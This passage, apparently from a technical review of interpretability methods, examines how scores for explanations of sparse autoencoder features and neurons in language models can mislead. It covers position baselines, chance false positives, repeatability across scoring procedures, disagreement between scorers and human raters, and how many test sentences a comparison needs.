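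The score of 0.88 is also less surprising than it first appears. An explanation of a feature's inputs describes when the feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Its decoder can also learn much more than the word "frozen" suggests. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's state, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Under the constraint, a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can move until its similarity to that feature is 0.6, while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

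The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for explanations, because its activation patterns are random apart from the thresholds. The result there is weaker, but if about 30 percent of arbitrary directions get explanations that score above 0.7, a researcher can't treat such a score as proof that the SAE has found a special direction. In the 2021 study of BERT, annotators similarly saw shared themes in most random directions. The random inactive passages also make the test easy.

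Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem when they tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, largely the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

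A less extreme comparison is between SAEs at different stages of training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin makes this comparison as part of an audit of SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. Two SAEBench measures failed more than one part of the audit, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs.

### Controls for a high score

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. On the same items, the real explanation must score higher than the best rule that doesn't use an explanation, and a shuffled explanation must score no higher than that rule. Jev meets both conditions on the clean passages if the rules are guesses about position. On Neuronpedia's stored passages, it fails the first because guessing the ninth token scores higher. The explanations may still be good, but the score on those passages can't show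 that they are.

Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions, giving active and inactive passages the same distribution of marks, and reporting how much of a simulation score comes from within passages. Researchers should also include the special token that marks the start of a text when they recompute activations. Chen's recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's with the token and 0.08 without it.

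Shuffled explanations are an easy control, since another feature's explanation is usually about a different subject. For the days-of-the-week unit, the explanation "Wednesday" would easily outscore a shuffled one. A harder control uses an explanation that is almost right. Zhang and Wang wrote such explanations for 80 artificial features by swapping the inputs that should activate each feature strongly with those that should activate it moderately. Their test, in which a model ranks three inputs by activation, gave the correct explanation a higher score than the swapped one for all 80 features. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because both explanations include the same inputs as activating the feature.

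Researchers who select or train an explanation using a score need to test it on new inputs and with a formula that has different weaknesses. If they optimised the explanation on generated sentences, they need to measure its recall on natural text, where the explanation "Wednesday" would fail. If they selected a description by simulation score, FADE's purity measure is useful because it can reveal strong activations that the description doesn't cover.

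Claims about what a model has learned need a comparison with an untrained model, and claims that an SAE has found special directions need one with a partly random SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training all three restricted versions on the same data as the new SAE and comparing them on each measure separately. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, compare SAEs without written explanations, because it is hard to separate the quality of the features from that of the explainer and the scorer. The narrower claim that a feature activates on the word "papers" needs none of these comparisons, since it can be true even of an untrained model.

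## Whether scores repeat when the procedure changes

### Luck in small tests

An explanation can also score well by luck, most easily when the test has few inputs. Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 neurons for ones that detect deception, using five sentences about deception and five neutral ones. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten activations belong to the deception sentences. For an unrelated neuron, all of these are equally likely, so the deception sentences have the five highest activations once in 252 tries:

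$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{1}{252}, \qquad \frac{10{,}000}{252} \approx 40$$

About 40 unrelated neurons would get a perfect score. If ten neurons do detect deception, four out of five perfect scores would be false alarms. With eight sentences of each kind, the expected number of false alarms drops below one. If the test only required a higher average on the deception sentences, about 5,000 unrelated neurons would pass.

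Adding negatives helps only up to a point. With $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, the AUC of an irrelevant explanation averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

For an irrelevant explanation, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.19 with five positives and five negatives, and still 0.13 with five positives and millions of negatives. In FADE's clarity test, Puri and colleagues use all 5.4 million sentences of their evaluation text as negatives, so nearly all the sampling error comes from the generated positives. They send the generator 15 requests, each for a list of texts. Clarity ignores the direction of a difference, so chance differences raise an irrelevant explanation's score above zero. Its average would be about 0.21 with five positives and 0.07 with fifty.

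### Changing one step at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues changed one step of the scoring procedure at a time and scored the same SAE features again. The features came from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The researchers calculated simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer, and made four kinds of change:

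- **Text collection.** They used the Pile, cleaned web pages (C4), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw.** Five times, they drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. Each draw also led to a new explanation.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation.
- **Wording.** They scored the original explanation and three paraphrases of it.

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

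$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score from run to run. If the variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Researchers conventionally call that good and anything below 0.5 poor. At zero, two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero.

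Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

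Simulation scores hardly depend on the wording but change completely from one draw to the next. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made them look too similar. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

Detection scores are the most consistent overall and fuzzing scores the least consistent, although fuzzing scores repeat best across draws. Fuzzing scores averaged 0.51 to 0.57 in every condition, and guessing gives 0.5. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences between features for a second run to reproduce. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with their version, so the low reliability may not apply to fuzzing in general.

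### Why the draw matters so much

The new explanations aren't the main reason scores change between draws. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws led to the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

The average simulation scores are more puzzling:

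| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The five averages differ widely and follow the same pattern in two unrelated models, so something was probably common to all the features in a draw. If each draw had chosen texts independently for each feature, chance differences would have averaged out over the 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features, and the five averages would be nearly equal. The software may, for example, have picked texts at the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature.

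These shifts explain only part of the low ICC. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, subtracting each draw's average would raise simulation's ICC to only about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

Small samples are another likely cause. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting an activation for each token, but they prompt the model for only one number per text. With ten texts, chance alone gives the correlation a standard deviation of about 0.33. OpenAI's original procedure compares predictions on 640 tokens, so its scores may repeat better than these.

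Detection used ten activating and ten inactive passages per feature. Suppose the scorer rejects every inactive passage and recognises 22 percent of the activating ones. Its score would be 0.61, about the average across the Pythia draws, and the choice of passages would add a random error of about 0.07. The spread between features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so most of that spread could be sampling error. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind in their main comparisons, which would reduce this error to about 0.02.

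### Rankings and SAE designs

Average scores can stay stable while individual scores change. Across the four text collections, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, although the ICC was only 0.15. This matters to anyone who uses scores to choose features for steering or inspection. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than two random sets of ten from the 239 features would, which is 0.4 features on average. After a change of wording, about seven of the top ten stayed the same.

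Explanations from different draws were very similar in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for Pythia, even though their scores disagreed. Comparing the explanations would therefore not reveal the disagreement in scores.

The researchers also compared three SAE designs. For every score, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did. In the main text, the draw accounts for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the design for less than 7 percent, while the figures in the appendix are 50 and 2 percent. A difference between scores in two papers may therefore come from their procedures rather than their SAEs.

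The result is less of a problem for a researcher who scores two SAEs with the same procedure. In the study's comparison on Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.76 on simulation and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns features in nested groups, averaged 0.60. Even with 100 features per SAE, the smallest sample in the study, that gap would be about three standard errors. But the Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on detection, and the two were level on fuzzing, so the simulation gap doesn't show that either design is more interpretable.

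Retraining an SAE can also change its results, which van der Ben and colleagues didn't test. Chanin compared four SAE variants, each trained from three random starting points. For sparse probing with a single feature, the starting point accounted for 71 percent of the variance in results, and the choice of SAE variant for only 5 percent. But the measures of reconstruction accuracy ranked the variants in the same order every time. Neither kind of measure is an explanation score, but the difference between them shows that repeatability depends heavily on the measure used.

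### Noise and real differences

A score can change for valid reasons. A unit that responds only to computer code, for example, should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. One Pythia feature had an explanation about bacteria and infection on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and one about computer viruses on GitHub (0.79). Both explanations may be right, and each describes only part of what activates the feature.

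Van der Ben and colleagues argue that such differences can't explain everything, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two general collections of web text. But much of the Pile isn't web text, which weakens that argument. The draws are better evidence of noise because they use the same feature and collection, so a good score should stay about the same across them.

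The study measures only whether scores repeat, not whether they identify good explanations. A repeatable score can still be wrong. For example, on passages with a position clue, a rule that ignores the explanation and always guesses the middle token would get similar scores in every run.

It also doesn't cover generated inputs, where its reassuring result about wording may not hold. In the SASC comparison, two explanations with nearly the same meaning got very different scores.

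Researchers could measure this by generating several separate sets of sentences from each explanation and calculating the ICC. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a similar check before comparing SAEs, with an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between top features as expected by chance. Their five draws for Pythia took about 6,000 model calls and six hours.

### Scorers and human raters

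The choice of scorer adds another source of variation. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether a concept was absent, partly present or clearly present in a sentence, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's:

| Model | Agreement when GPT-4o says "absent" | Agreement when GPT-4o says "clearly present" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 86% |
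| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 79% |

Agreement of 82 percent is worse than it looks because most sentences don't contain the concept. GPT-4o rated the concept absent about 243,000 times and clearly present about 20,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with about 44,000 of the "absent" ratings, more than twice the number GPT-4o rated clearly present. In FADE, any of these sentences that Llama rated "clearly present" would count as false examples of the concept. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so the table measures agreement, not accuracy.

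Paulo and colleagues found that detection and fuzzing scores were lower when a smaller model did the scoring. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results on both tests, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted activating passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With 81 explanations, the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

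Human raters also disagree with each other. In the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for the vision transformer's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a set of test images, so careful raters can agree much more closely. Because the crowd's agreement was so low, the researchers combined its ratings using a statistical model of rater error, which reduced the number of ratings needed about fivefold.

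In the team's trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings, which would cost $3.20 at 0.4 cents each. Combining human ratings with SigLIP worked best between about 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above that. The trial used classes with little ambiguity, which probably favoured SigLIP. Using SigLIP to choose which images to rate cut the error from 68 to 9 percent for the concepts it recognised best, but barely helped for those it recognised worst.

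The ranking of explanation methods changed less than their scores did. Linear Explanations ranked first under three ways of combining the ratings. But without SigLIP's estimates, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either model, even with 100 neurons from each.

### How many probes a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two explanations has the higher precision. If their true precisions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of generated sentences needed for each is about

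$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. Halving the difference requires about four times as many sentences:

| Precisions | Sentences per explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 79 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 353 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | 1,467 |

Huang and colleagues' audit used 20 sentences per explanation, which is too few for any of these comparisons. At a precision of 0.64, a single neuron's result has a standard error of 0.11. The average over 300 neurons is much more certain.

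To compare two methods of writing explanations, it is usually better to test more units than to write more sentences for each. Let $U$ be the number of units, $n$ the number of sentences per explanation, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true difference between the methods from unit to unit. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + v/n}{U}}$$

where $v$ is the sum in square brackets in the previous formula. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3, $v$ is 0.45 and the budget is 2,000 sentences per method. Testing 20 units with 100 sentences each gives a standard error of 0.069. With 400 units and five sentences each, it is 0.021. The second design compares the methods more precisely, but can't show which individual explanations are good.

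Both formulas treat the sentences as independent, but sentences from one generator tend to resemble each other. If the results for any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ sentences provide only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 sentences are worth about four, and even 353 are worth fewer than five. More sentences from the same prompt would measure precision on that generator's typical sentences more exactly, but reveal little about other inputs that fit the explanation. For that, the researcher needs different prompts, different generators and existing text.
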